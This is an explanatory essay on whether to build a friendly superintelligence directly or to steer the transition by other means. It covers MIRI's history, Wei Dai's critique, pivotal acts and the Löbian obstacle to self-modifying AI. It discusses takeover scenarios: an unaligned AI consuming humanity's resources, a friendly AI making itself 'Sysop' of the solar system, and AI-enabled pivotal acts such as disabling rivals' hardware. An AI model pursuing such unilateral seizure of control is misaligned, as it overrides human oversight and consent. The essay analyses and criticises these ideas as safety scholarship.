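# Building a Friendly AI Directly or Steering the Transition to Superintelligence by Other Means

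## The two strategies and where the distinction comes from

A superintelligence is a mind, either artificial or an enhanced human, that is far more capable than any present human in nearly every field. People who expect one to appear have long disagreed about who should build it. The direct strategy is to work out how to build a superintelligent AI that acts well by human values and then build it, usually in one small, careful group. The steering strategy leaves that job to other people or a later generation, and tries to improve the outcome by making people more intelligent first, delaying AI, or changing what other developers build.

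The disagreement took shape around 2011 among people who wrote on the same website and shared most of their premises, so it is unusually easy to see where they differ.

### The shared premises

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on early computers with Alan Turing, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could then design an even better one. This process is called the intelligence explosion, and older texts call the whole transition the Singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) trace the idea from Turing's papers of 1950 and 1951 through John von Neumann and Good to Vernor Vinge.

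The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on whether the gains compound. Suppose the ability I of a self-improving system grows at the rate dI/dt = cI^p. If p is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and I becomes infinite at a finite date. No physical system can do that, but it could follow the curve for a while. If p is less than 1, the doublings slow down and there is no explosion. Nobody in 2011 knew the value of p, and ability may not be a single number. A fast explosion would leave people little time to correct a first AI that turns out badly.

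The other shared premise is that being intelligent does not give an AI human values. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and a critic of the people who made this argument, summarized it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The AI acts on a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes and so determines which of them the AI works towards. A friendly function is one "reasonably harmonious with what humans want". But the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible, so a function written without great care will favor something else. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can use up the atoms and energy that people depend on without hating anyone, because its utility function does not count the loss of those people. The problem of giving an AI the goals it ought to have is now called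 alignment.

Not everyone on the website accepted this. In *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* (2012) a game developer pointed out that evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence, has no trace of friendliness in it, and yet the species it produced signs treaties to protect whales and keeps cats without eating them. For an AI to destroy humanity, the developer argued, several things must hold together:

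- The AI has to survive its own self-improvement, whereas a chess program with permission to edit its own scoring of positions will simply break itself.
- It must have no preference for keeping complicated things that it could never restore.
- It must want resources at once, and refuse to give up even a small fraction of them, or accept a small delay, to keep people alive.

This somewhat weakens the claim that an AI without friendly goals would "almost certainly" kill everyone. It does less to weaken the case for worry, because evolution is a single example, and humans have exterminated many other species even though they protect whales.

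### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with the backing of two donors. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Institute originally aimed to bring about the Singularity soon by writing the AI that would start it. Yudkowsky at first assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what was right and act on it. He abandoned that view, and by about 2003 the Institute had turned to the friendliness problem of what goals to give a self-improving AI and how to make sure it keeps them as it improves.

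After this turn, the goal was still to build a working AI, but nobody should start building it until the theory was ready. Yudkowsky complained in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that people at AI conferences recognised those who claimed to know how to build a general AI and those who worked on narrow AI because they did not know how, but had no category for someone trying to get "from an incomplete map of FAI to a complete map of FAI" (FAI is the community's abbreviation for friendly AI, and UFAI for unfriendly AI).

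This was the best-known version of the direct strategy when the argument over it began. Since 2023, however, MIRI has prioritized seeking an international halt to AI development over its own research.

### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, presented the alternative on Less Wrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, Dai (2011) was surprised that so few people there had discussed the question "In what direction should we nudge the future", with the goal of a positive Singularity. By "we" he meant the Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the community around the forum.

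Dai also explained why he had worded the question that way. He thought Yudkowsky instinctively preferred something closer to "What quest should we embark upon to save the world?" Dai worried that talk of quests engages a part of the brain that evolved mainly for signalling, or showing other people what sort of person one is, rather than for planning. He also rejected the more exact question of which strategy maximises expected utility, because people cannot grasp it intuitively and lack the tools to answer it formally.

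The choice of words affects which answers come to mind. A quest is something a person completes, so the word suggests answers like "build the friendly AI". A nudge acts on something already in motion, mostly under other people's power, so the word leads people to ask which small push would do the most good. The wording alone proves nothing, though. Someone who starts from nudges could conclude that the best one is to build the AI, and Dai himself asked whether his framing was right.

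He still assumed that humanity will sooner or later want at least one friendly superintelligence, made either from scratch or by improving human minds. Without one, he reasoned, an unfriendly superintelligence will eventually arise or civilisation will collapse, because a world in which nothing exceeds ordinary human intelligence is unlikely to stay that way for billions of years. He added that such a world did not seem particularly desirable either.

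One commenter on Dai's post questioned this assumption. If the goals are to cure ageing, end scarcity and settle space, perhaps a group of enhanced people with IQs around 250 could achieve all of this, and nobody would need a general AI in the near future. That is a fair question about timing, but it does not contradict the assumption, because Dai had allowed for superintelligence through improved human minds, and the commenter expected that people might still develop general AI later, in small steps. The strategies therefore differ on who should build the friendly superintelligence, when, and after what preparation. Dai was inclined to wait for more capable people, because he thought present humans had a low chance of success and a high chance of producing an unfriendly AI by accident.

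In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, began a series of posts titled *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He built the introduction around Dai's question, replacing "Singularity" with "intelligence explosion". He thought strategy work was necessary because nobody can run several intelligence explosions and see which goes best, so people have to predict. He wanted to know, among other things, which research problems are safe to discuss in public, how to avoid an arms race, and how anyone could be sure that a team building a friendly AI would be altruistic. He also said he had no fixed commitment to building a friendly AI, and certainly none to doing it with a handful of researchers in a basement. The head of the organisation most closely associated with the direct strategy was therefore treating it, at least in public, as one option among several.

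Dai thought even this framing was too narrow. In *Against "AI risk"* (2012) he asked why the title assumed, before any analysis, that both the risks and the opportunities had to do with AI. He listed other ways for the future to go wrong, such as war, engineered disease, bad philosophies that spread and override people's values, and a crowded world of uploaded minds living at subsistence. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Institute, answered that the uploads counted as AI on standard definitions and that the remaining dangers were smaller or less neglected. They were partly arguing about a label, but in the exchange Dai restated the goal in terms either side could accept. He said the real problem was "how do we build or become a superintelligence that shares our values", and the words "or become" allow for the steering strategy.

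### Researching, building and encouraging

Much of the argument goes wrong because people treat three activities as one. Researching friendliness means working out what a friendly AI would be and how to tell whether an AI is friendly. Intending to build means planning to use the results oneself. Encouraging means getting other people to build an AI, or to build it in a particular way. Karnofsky's summary of the Institute's case links the first two by saying that whoever develops a theory of friendliness could use it to build a friendly AI directly. The same person could also give the theory to other developers or leave it unused for decades.

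People combined these views in different ways. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* favored research without any plan to build an AI soon, and suggested writing better textbooks on friendliness theory so that future people, uploaded or with improved intelligence, would have a better chance of getting it right. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute doubted that anyone could finish a friendly AI in time, and wanted to push other developers towards "oracle" AIs that only answer questions. He did not advocate building oracles, but if somebody was going to build general AIs anyway, he wanted the first ones to be oracles.

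The clearest case comes from the discussion under *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, which was under way by May 2012. One participant, whose position matches Dai's of the year before, had privately helped the Institute in various ways, which he thought of as helping people he knew and liked. He would not call himself a supporter, partly because that identity might cloud his judgement and partly because the public still associated the Institute with wanting to build a friendly AI directly, which he called "a bad idea according to my best guess". His objection is limited to building the AI and to being taken for someone who endorses that, and he continues to help some of the people who do the research.

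It is unclear how separate the two activities are. In *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), discussion notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one speaker held that some strategic knowledge comes only from technical work. His example was how many AIs worse than a paperclip maker lie close to a friendly one in the space of possible designs, and how much extra effort it takes to avoid them. He expected to learn this "from trying to build the systems", not from armchair philosophy. If he was right, people who stay away from building also give up some of the evidence on whether building is wise. Research can also help the wrong builder whatever the researcher intends, so the two strategies can have overlapping effects even when their motives differ.

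### What else one could do

By 2012, critics of the direct strategy had proposed many alternatives. *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (Dai, 2012) collects most of those below, but delay and better public reasoning come from Dai's 2011 post.

- Raise human intelligence by genetic, medical or computational means, so that abler people take on the problem (intelligence amplification).
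- Run detailed copies of particular human brains as software, and let those people do the work at higher speed or with improved minds (whole brain emulation, or uploading).
- Slow or halt significant AI development until the people or the theory are ready.
- Steer developers towards AI that answers questions or checks proofs and does not act on its own.
- Work on mainstream approaches to general AI, or trust that the researchers there know what they are doing.
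- Improve computer security, so that a runaway AI would find it harder to spread from machine to machine.
- Improve laws and institutions, so that society handles the transition better when it comes.
- Raise the general standard of reasoning, which might help any of the other plans.

Dai's list also included dropping the subject and working on something more mundane, which hardly counts as steering.

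The length of the list bothered him. Critics agreed that the Institute's plan was wrong but on little else, and he noticed that he tended to be most optimistic about the technologies he had studied least. A reader replied that critics could be very good judges and still agree only on what they reject. In the reader's example, three critics each narrow 10,000 possible lines of research to ten, made up of the right one and nine wrong ones chosen at random. Together they endorse at most 28 lines, so a wrong proposal has roughly a 0.3% chance of appearing on any critic's list, and all three will almost certainly reject it. But if each critic then picks a favourite at random from his ten, the chance that all three pick the right one is one in a thousand.

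Dai accepted that disagreement among the critics does not vindicate the direct strategy, but he saw a practical problem. People disagreed about whether a given approach would help, do nothing or do harm, so it was not safe to assume that raising money for the few most popular ideas would do some good. Averaging the answers would not solve this, because biases that many people share do not cancel out.

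Dai's own preference has changed little. In a later exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a correspondent described Dai's plan A as pausing AI and enhancing human intelligence, agreed with it, and asked what plan B was if the pause never happened.

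## The case for building a friendly AI directly

Yudkowsky developed his argument for the direct strategy in essays between 2001 and 2008. He argued that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, and that nearly every set of goals it might have would be bad for people. Once it has improved itself far enough, nobody can correct those goals. The first superintelligence therefore has to be friendly, and the people who see this should be the ones to build it. Many people who reject the conclusion still accept some of the steps.

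### Somebody will build one

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) expected self-modifying AI to be the easiest route to minds above the human level, so he thought humanity's future would very probably depend on such an AI. Other routes needed money, and he saw no source of it. In a December 2002 message, which a reader later quoted in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he offered all his ideas for enhancing human intelligence to anyone who had at least $100 million a year to spend and a way to get past the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration. Nobody had come forward, and computers kept getting faster.

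He did not count on laws to hold AI back either. In the table of contents of the 2001 document, he marked the policies of regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

This step requires only that at least one project, anywhere, eventually succeeds, so it holds even if the predicted dates are far off. It would fail if an authority could stop every project for as long as the danger lasts.

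### Nearly all goals are bad, and bad goals do not correct themselves

In a 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy that Open Philanthropy published, the MIRI side thought there was little room for error. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were answering questions from Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser gave the example of an AI that gets everything about human values right except consciousness. He thought it would deliver none of the value of a good future, rather than 99% of it, because nobody would be there to experience it.

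Yudkowsky added a reason why such a mistake would last. When an AI has a false belief, "reality bites back." If it thinks things fall upward, its predictions fail, and the healthy parts of the system can notice. Values get no such feedback. If 10% of an AI's utility function is changed, nothing that happens in the world will alert the rest of the system to the error. An AI that wants paperclips can learn everything about people and still want paperclips.

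Steinhardt objected that an AI that has to predict people will need a concept of what they really want, as distinct from what someone can trick them into accepting, so the target may not be so hard to find. Yudkowsky replied that the useful concept for a paperclip maker is what humans will agree to, which includes all the ways of fooling them. But Steinhardt had already granted the more important point, that an AI could have the right concept and still have nothing connecting it to its actions. If Steinhardt is right, the premise still holds but the problem is smaller, because people would have to make an AI care about something it already understands, which sounds more tractable than describing human values from scratch.

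### After a fast takeoff it is too late

Yudkowsky listed his positions on speed, without defending them, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). In what he took to be the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values drift as it does. Once it is clever enough to guarantee that further changes preserve its goals, its values are fixed for good, whatever they are by then. He wanted the guarantee to be there from the beginning and to hold through a billion successive changes.

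He also argued that a takeoff, if it happened at all, would probably look fast to humans. A processor running at two billion cycles per second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. A week and a century are very different to people, but four powers of ten is a narrow range for machines, and he saw no reason for a self-improving AI's takeoff to fall within it. His case did not require a takeoff within a week, since two years would also be fast enough.

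The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's regular opponent, answered that if people could see the AI after one year of a two-year takeoff, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky said the takeoff would happen inside one project, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. That may be true, but a reckless project can keep secrets just as well.

Another reader doubted that one self-improvement leads to another at all. A program that learns to make its own loops run faster has improved itself once, in one way, and may have nothing further to improve. Programming tools have made this kind of improvement for decades. The reader expected machines to take over their own design gradually, with people still reviewing the code well into the process. The claim that self-improvement compounds is probably the most vulnerable step in the argument. If capability grows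 slowly enough for people to watch an AI misbehave, switch it off and build a better one, then the first attempt does not have to be right, and the rest of the case is much less urgent.

### Why the people who understand should do the building

Yudkowsky's best-known essay on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006, published as a book chapter in 2008), opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He meant himself as well as others. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how, in late 2002, he realized that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone, including him, to the extent that the proposal was coherent enough to do anything.

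He concluded from this that he was "not being graded on a curve", and that even the best project in the world, run by nice people who follow all the rules of science, can still kill everyone. The only policy that would have saved him when he knew less was to refuse to proceed until he knew it was safe. Good intentions are common, in his view, and a person is qualified to build a superintelligence only if they understand that one mistake could be fatal and can tell a strong assurance from a weak one.

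Such people could still try to persuade everybody else instead of forming a group to build the AI themselves. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A strategy that needs most AI developers to behave well can work if a majority of friendly AIs can keep a few unfriendly ones in check, roughly as societies coped with criminals before nuclear and biological weapons existed. But if the first AI past some threshold can determine the outcome alone, a friendly majority doesn't help, and one careful group may be enough. Yudkowsky also considered the small-group route more practical. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than achieving global political change, and that anyone unwilling to spend a whole life on the political route should not bother with it.

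In 2011, Carl Shulman added that a small team with very high standards of proof can abandon a line of research that it cannot show to be safe. Commercial laboratories and governments find this harder because they have to consider investors, rivals and voters.

An early objection appeared in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, from a reader who restated the plan as solving friendliness first and building a powerful AI only afterwards. Another commenter addressed him as Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later. The objector thought people who work without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things. He also expected the theory to take longer than the first powerful AI, so the careful group was unlikely to finish first. The reply was that there is no point in arriving sooner unless the plan leads somewhere good. That is a good reason not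 to skip the safety work, but it doesn't show that the people doing it will finish in time.

A third reader hoped that if one group finished the theory while another finished the AI, somebody might be able to combine them. Yudkowsky ruled most of this out in the 2013 conversation, though he thought individual parts of an existing AI could be used in a friendly one. He did not think friendliness could be added to a finished architecture, so the people who build the AI must work with friendliness in mind from the start. This strengthens the case for a dedicated builder, but it also makes the plan more fragile, since a good theory is worth very little if it arrives late.

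### Rival projects and the pivotal act

Even if the careful group builds a friendly AI, other people can still build an unfriendly one the following year. Yudkowsky answered in 2001 that the friendly AI would deal with them.

He explained it through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in many independent, peaceful communities. Yudkowsky did not believe the peace would last. He argued that if every new superintelligence runs its own territory by its own rules, most may be good, but eventually one will be an aggressor and swallow everyone without perfect defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each new superintelligence had an independent 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor, the chance of getting through 52 of them without one would be (51/52)^52, or about 36%. After 200, it would be about 2%.

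Perfect defences would solve this, but then nobody could stop a community whose rulers tortured trillions of minds. For these reasons he thought a friendly AI would probably make itself the "Sysop" of the solar system, something like an operating system beneath everything else. People could do as they liked with their own share of matter, except turn it into a weapon or use it to build a mind to abuse.

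Yudkowsky insisted that the Sysop was a forecast and that the programmers would have no say in whether a friendly AI became one. If someone showed that the dangers were unreal or that a Sysop would not help, the AI would not become one. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) took the choice of goals away from the programmers too, proposing that the AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected longer. Hanson still objected, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world "as an act of war against them". Yudkowsky thought it unfair to describe such a scrupulous procedure as a declaration of war. But Hanson was talking about how other people would react, and they may react badly to a fair procedure that nobody asked them about.

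By 2013 the ambition had shrunk somewhat. Yudkowsky described to Karnofsky an interim state in which the builders roughly know what a fully friendly AI should do but don't trust themselves to get it right on the first attempt, so they build something weaker and keep humans involved. He thought they should use this weaker AI to get out of the interim state, not to "optimize the galaxy".

MIRI developed this into the idea of a pivotal act: a single action, usually taken with the help of a powerful but limited AI, that prevents anyone else from building an unfriendly one. One participant in later discussions tentatively dated the change of aim to around 2016. Examples in the articles that set out the idea include uploading human researchers and running them at closer to machine speed, and preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, even if only temporarily. Someone who took part in discussions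 at MIRI remembered talk of melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. When this person suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars instead, they were told it had to be much bigger than that "to fix the game board".

The same articles acknowledged a drawback of a limited AI that carries out tasks for its operators. It tempts them for as long as they use it, whereas a fully independent friendly AI tempts its makers mainly while they are building it.

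Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had earlier worked at MIRI, argued against the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He asked readers to imagine an institution that plans to shut down every other AI project by force, for instance by hacking rivals' computers or sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware. Critch argued that the plan does harm years before anybody has an AI that could carry it out. Other developers who hear of it have reason to fear the institution and to race it. Hiring becomes awkward because the institution needs staff who are comfortable with drastic unilateral action, and such people may not trust one another for long. He also argued that even if the world needs to stop dangerous AI projects, it doesn't follow that one AI team must do it. A team with technology that good could show it to governments and leave the enforcement to them.

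In June 2022, Yudkowsky restated the opposing argument in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that a team gains little by avoiding destroying the world if another team destroys it soon afterwards, so someone has to act on a scale large enough to stop the other teams. He did not believe that an AI weak enough to be safe without a solution to alignment could do this.

In the 2013 conversation, Karnofsky pointed out that people have sometimes agreed to hold off on a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, often with a government taking control of it. Yudkowsky doubted that AI could be left to governments, because he did not expect politicians to grasp the problem. He ranked dangers by how easily governments can understand them, from asteroids through global warming and engineered viruses to nanotechnology and AI, and thought governments could understand the dangers only up to a point somewhere between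 engineered viruses and nanotechnology. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt, which needs governments that understand AI well enough to ban it, so its work depends on his ranking having been too pessimistic.

Another defence of pivotal acts, from December 2025, is that critics read too much into the name. On this view, a pivotal act is any sufficiently large helpful action, including an international ban. This definition avoids most of Critch's objection, but only by dropping the part of the idea he objected to.

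### The plan as MIRI stated it

In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a friendly AI and then "go and actually build one". He said the Institute rested on the theory that somebody has to do it, and "'Someone' is us." He also mentioned drawing attention to the problem and encouraging others to work on it. *Reducing long-term catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2010), which he wrote with several co-authors, had described the Institute's work more modestly as "research, education, and conferences".

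In the 2013 conversation he was nearly as blunt as in the video. He said civilisation did not seem to be handling friendliness on its own and he did not expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it". MIRI would gather people who could map out the theoretical problems, find the money to pay them, and hold research workshops. He now added that the AI did not have to be built in "MIRI's basement". Another project could build it, provided its level of concern was far above what he saw in existing AI projects. He had never had much hope of approaching a random AI project thirty years later with results that would make its AI safe.

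Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and his team. He wanted friendliness to become an academic field on the scale of string theory, with a large, varied community of brilliant people. Yudkowsky said he would find that more attractive if he could picture humanity surviving a world in which everybody knew how to build a friendly AI and, five years earlier, nobody had known how to build an AI at all. Karnofsky was in some ways more pessimistic than Yudkowsky, since he put the odds of solving the problem by pure theory at basically zero and wanted to wait until people had more advanced AI to experiment on. Muehlhauser agreed it was reasonable to ask how a nonprofit could finish before the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that he did not "really process things in those terms". He saw a problem and tried to pull resources towards it. His answer was honest, but it didn't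 address the objection about timing that Legg had raised five years earlier.

They also argued over what MIRI's people had that good academics lacked. Yudkowsky declined to offer a theory and said only that people kept inventing schemes for friendly AI without asking how those schemes could go wrong, a question any computer-security expert would routinely ask. Karnofsky replied that people treat any subject this way until they take it seriously, and that they get much smarter about it once it gains some standing. Amodei pointed out that all of Yudkowsky's examples came from friendly AI, the field whose importance they were debating. Karnofsky and Amodei had the stronger argument, because the step from "someone must build it" to "we must build it" holds only if the relevant understanding is rare and stays rare, and Yudkowsky offered evidence only that it was rare in 2013.

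### Was building ever the main plan?

In December 2025 Dai published a criticism of the direct strategy, describing the central debate of those years as one over MIRI's plan "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world". A reader who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade disagreed. As he remembered it, the plan had always been to make technical progress on alignment, build a public research field around it, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. He saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world oneself and telling whoever was going to build a powerful AI anyway what they should do with it.

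Others cited the 2011 video and two documents from 2001. Dai explained that he had meant the period more than twelve years earlier, though he believed that a modified plan, to build a more limited AI, had lasted well beyond it. He guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the most eager to build an AI and the most influential.

The record up to 2013 supports Dai on what Yudkowsky intended and Dai's critic on how MIRI spent its time. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that for most of its history MIRI had done strategy research, community-building and rationality training, and had turned to technical work only once other organisations took those over. Researching friendliness and building an AI were also less distinct than either side suggested. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky estimated that 10% of the work on friendliness lay in getting the goals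 right and 90% in designing the rest of the AI so that the goals kept working as it improved. If he was right, anyone who finished the research would have most of a design for the AI.

Later events are harder to establish because MIRI kept its research confidential by default for four or five years. Dai's critic accepted that MIRI may have leaned towards building an AI itself during that period. MIRI then concluded that the approach would not work and changed course, which he took as a success for Shulman's prediction that a small team would know when to stop. This is some evidence for the prediction, but the team stopped because its research was failing, which is easier than stopping when it has a working AI and a rival is a few months behind.

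After rereading the old threads, the critic, too, conceded that people really had argued for building a friendly AI and against putting human intelligence enhancement first. Enhancement now seemed to him a much better bet.

### "Every other possible plan is even worse"

Another participant in the same discussion, who called his comment about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy, offered a more modest defence. He had always understood the pitch as "This is a very bad plan, but every other possible plan is even worse." If that was the pitch, Dai had to offer an alternative for comparison, because everybody already knew the plan's faults and listing them would not refute it.

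The commenter argued that the situation itself creates the faults. If governments built the first superintelligence together, in a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, the procedure would be more democratic. But the staff would still have to settle deep questions of ethics themselves, and they would still overlook safety problems that are hard to recognise. A few key people would probably end up in a position to seize enormous power, and the laboratory would expose the whole world to a risk that most of the world had not accepted. If it paused to wait for global consent, someone else would build a superintelligence in the meantime. The commenter favoured delay where possible, but he expected somebody to build a superintelligence eventually. As he understood Yudkowsky's present view, delay might gain a decade or two at most, after which people would still need a different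 plan. The commenter also doubted that more geniuses would change much, since geniuses speed up dangerous AI as well as safe AI.

Yudkowsky's claims in the 2008 chapter were closer to this than his video suggests. He wrote that he was not strongly confident that friendly AI was easier or safer than augmenting humans, and that he might switch jobs if someone found a better technique. Dai accepted that a comparison was fair and said the alternative he had favoured since 2011 was to enhance human intelligence first and try to delay AI in the meantime.

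The defence works only if several conditions hold. Nobody can hold off superintelligence for good, and any delay must not produce better builders. Otherwise the best plan is to delay first and build later, which the defence does not rule out. The faults must be about as bad in every project, but a team that outsiders cannot inspect may well overlook more than a large public one. The direct attempt must have a real chance of success, because a plan that is certain to finish too late is not the least bad option, however careful the work. A failed attempt must also do no more damage than the failure of the alternatives. A group that gets most of the way to a friendly AI could leave its designs to less careful people, or switch on something with almost the right values, and either could be worse than never having tried.

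## What a proof of friendliness would have to show

A group that refuses to switch on an AI until it knows the AI is safe needs a way to establish that, and Yudkowsky had mathematical proof in mind. He hoped to prove that an AI that starts with good goals will still have them after rewriting itself many times. People often took "provably friendly" to mean a broader guarantee that everything would turn out well.

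### Goals and outcomes

In 2010, Yudkowsky and his co-authors hoped for a guarantee about what an AI is trying to do, given what it knows, but did not expect one about what happens when it tries. They used the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Nobody can conclude from Deep Blue's code that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but inspecting it might show that it searches for positions in which it wins rather than ones in which it loses.

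Proving something about an AI's goals looked more promising than proving something about outcomes. Computer chips are almost perfectly deterministic, so a mathematical description of a program very closely matches how it actually runs. An AI can also recover from a failed tactic, but perhaps not from a bad change to its own goals, and proponents thought it might have to make a million changes to its code in a row without a single catastrophic one.

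The AI would at least have a motive to get this right. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. Most goals should be stable for the same reason, provided the AI can correctly predict what a change will do to it.

For an AI's goals to survive many changes to the AI, each change must have a very small chance of corrupting them. Suppose that chance is p, independently for each change. The goals then survive n changes with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million and n is a million, that probability is about 37%. Raising it to 99% over the same number of changes requires a p of about one in a hundred million.

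Yudkowsky thought this arithmetic need not apply to proofs. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints his explanation from a message of September 2005. A proof is not certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent without anyone knowing it. But if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. He was thinking of computer chips. No algorithm of the time could find a correctness proof for a chip unaided, but a machine could verify one once people had chosen the intermediate results.

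Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2013 piece, reported that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people misunderstood it so often. At first he couldn't find Yudkowsky using it, but a reader then sent him "provably correct Friendly AI" and similar phrases from 2008. Muehlhauser's own version was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and he added that without a proof it definitely wouldn't.

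The part about "definitely" is much harder to defend. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Steinhardt asked whether statistical guarantees would be enough. Yudkowsky said he trusted them only for what they cover. After a thousand successful draws from a barrel whose contents don't change, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1-in-1000 chance of failing. But he argued that an AI that has just become superintelligent works under conditions it was never tested in, so it is not another draw from the same barrel. He would accept a real 99.999% guarantee, but he did not believe that testing could provide even 90%.

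Rare failures would be hard to rule out by testing, even if the conditions stayed the same. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a hundred million, a tester needs about 300 million trials without a failure.

Muehlhauser compared building a friendly AI to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove things about others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt replied that space is an unusually easy place to design for, "because there’s not that much stuff", and that messier settings would take more than theorem-proving. The two positions were closer than this exchange suggests, since Yudkowsky wanted rigour mainly in the parts of an AI that choose its policies and rewrite its code. When Amodei asked about a statistically trained vision system, Yudkowsky was basically happy to include one in a friendly AI, so long as people understood its learning algorithm and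 the system made no policy decisions. MIRI also considered designs in which only the top layer of control is open to formal proof.

They therefore wanted to prove, roughly, that whatever this AI turns itself into will pursue the same goal. For that to lead to a good outcome, the AI has to be able to prove such things about its successors, the goal has to be one that people would be glad to see pursued, and the mathematics has to match the physical world.

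### Löb's theorem

Suppose an AI manages a dam and reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, meaning that the water stays below the top of the dam. This AI, the parent, aims to replace itself with a child AI that plans better and follows the same rule.

To approve the child, the parent has to prove that everything the child does will be safe. It can't go through the child's actions one by one, because the child will come up with plans that the parent has never thought of. But it can read the child's code, so it can prove this much:

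- If the child takes action b, then T proves that b is safe.

What it needs is:

- If the child takes action b, then b is safe.

The parent still has to prove, inside T, that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove a statement of this form only if it can already prove that b is safe. This restriction applies even though the assumption looks harmless and the parent routinely acts on T's proofs.

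Löb's theorem states that, for any sentence φ, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ, where □φ means "T proves φ". So the parent can prove the link for a particular plan only if it can already prove that plan safe without the link. The parent would then have to do all the child's thinking in advance, which would make building the child pointless.

The proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Arithmetic is rich enough to express a sentence ψ which amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. The following argument then goes through inside T:

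1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves that it proves ψ, because checking a proof is simple arithmetic.
2. Put together, ψ and the fact that T proves ψ give φ. So T proves φ.
3. By the assumption, φ is then true.
4. So if T proves ψ, then φ. But that is ψ itself, and T has now proved it.
5. Since T has proved ψ, it can also prove that it has done so, and φ follows.

If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent. The theorem then gives Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

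The parent could work in a stronger theory, T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, and then approve a child that works in T. But the child faces the same problem with a grandchild, and can approve only one that works in a still weaker theory. An AI that starts with a hundred extra layers of trust can have a chain of a hundred successors, and the last cannot approve another. A million code changes would need a million layers. MIRI's researchers named this the Löbian obstacle.

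It is less clear that everyone who builds a powerful AI has to overcome this obstacle. Steinhardt disagreed that people in AI widely saw reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, which invites people to join later work on the same agenda, suggested assuming a "fixed meta level", where an outer part of the system stays the same and only the part inside it becomes more capable. At the dam, the outer part could be a checker that nobody can rewrite and that requires a proof for every movement of the gates. The checker never has to prove anything about itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't come up.

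With this approach, the AI can never improve the checker or its axioms. The commenter accepted that limitation for an AI meant only for a pivotal act, but still thought the full problem mattered for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence. This seems about right, so the obstacle is most serious for the most ambitious version of the direct strategy.

### Partial remedies

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it will approve a successor much like itself, with the same goals, which will approve another in turn, and so on. They found technical ways to do this without running out of layers. One method replaces the fixed number of layers with an unspecified number, so that parent and child can use the same axioms. They did not claim to have solved the underlying puzzle.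 Their agents operated mostly in deterministic worlds, the extension to probabilities was very crude, and they left open how a self-modifying agent that deals in probabilities should make decisions.

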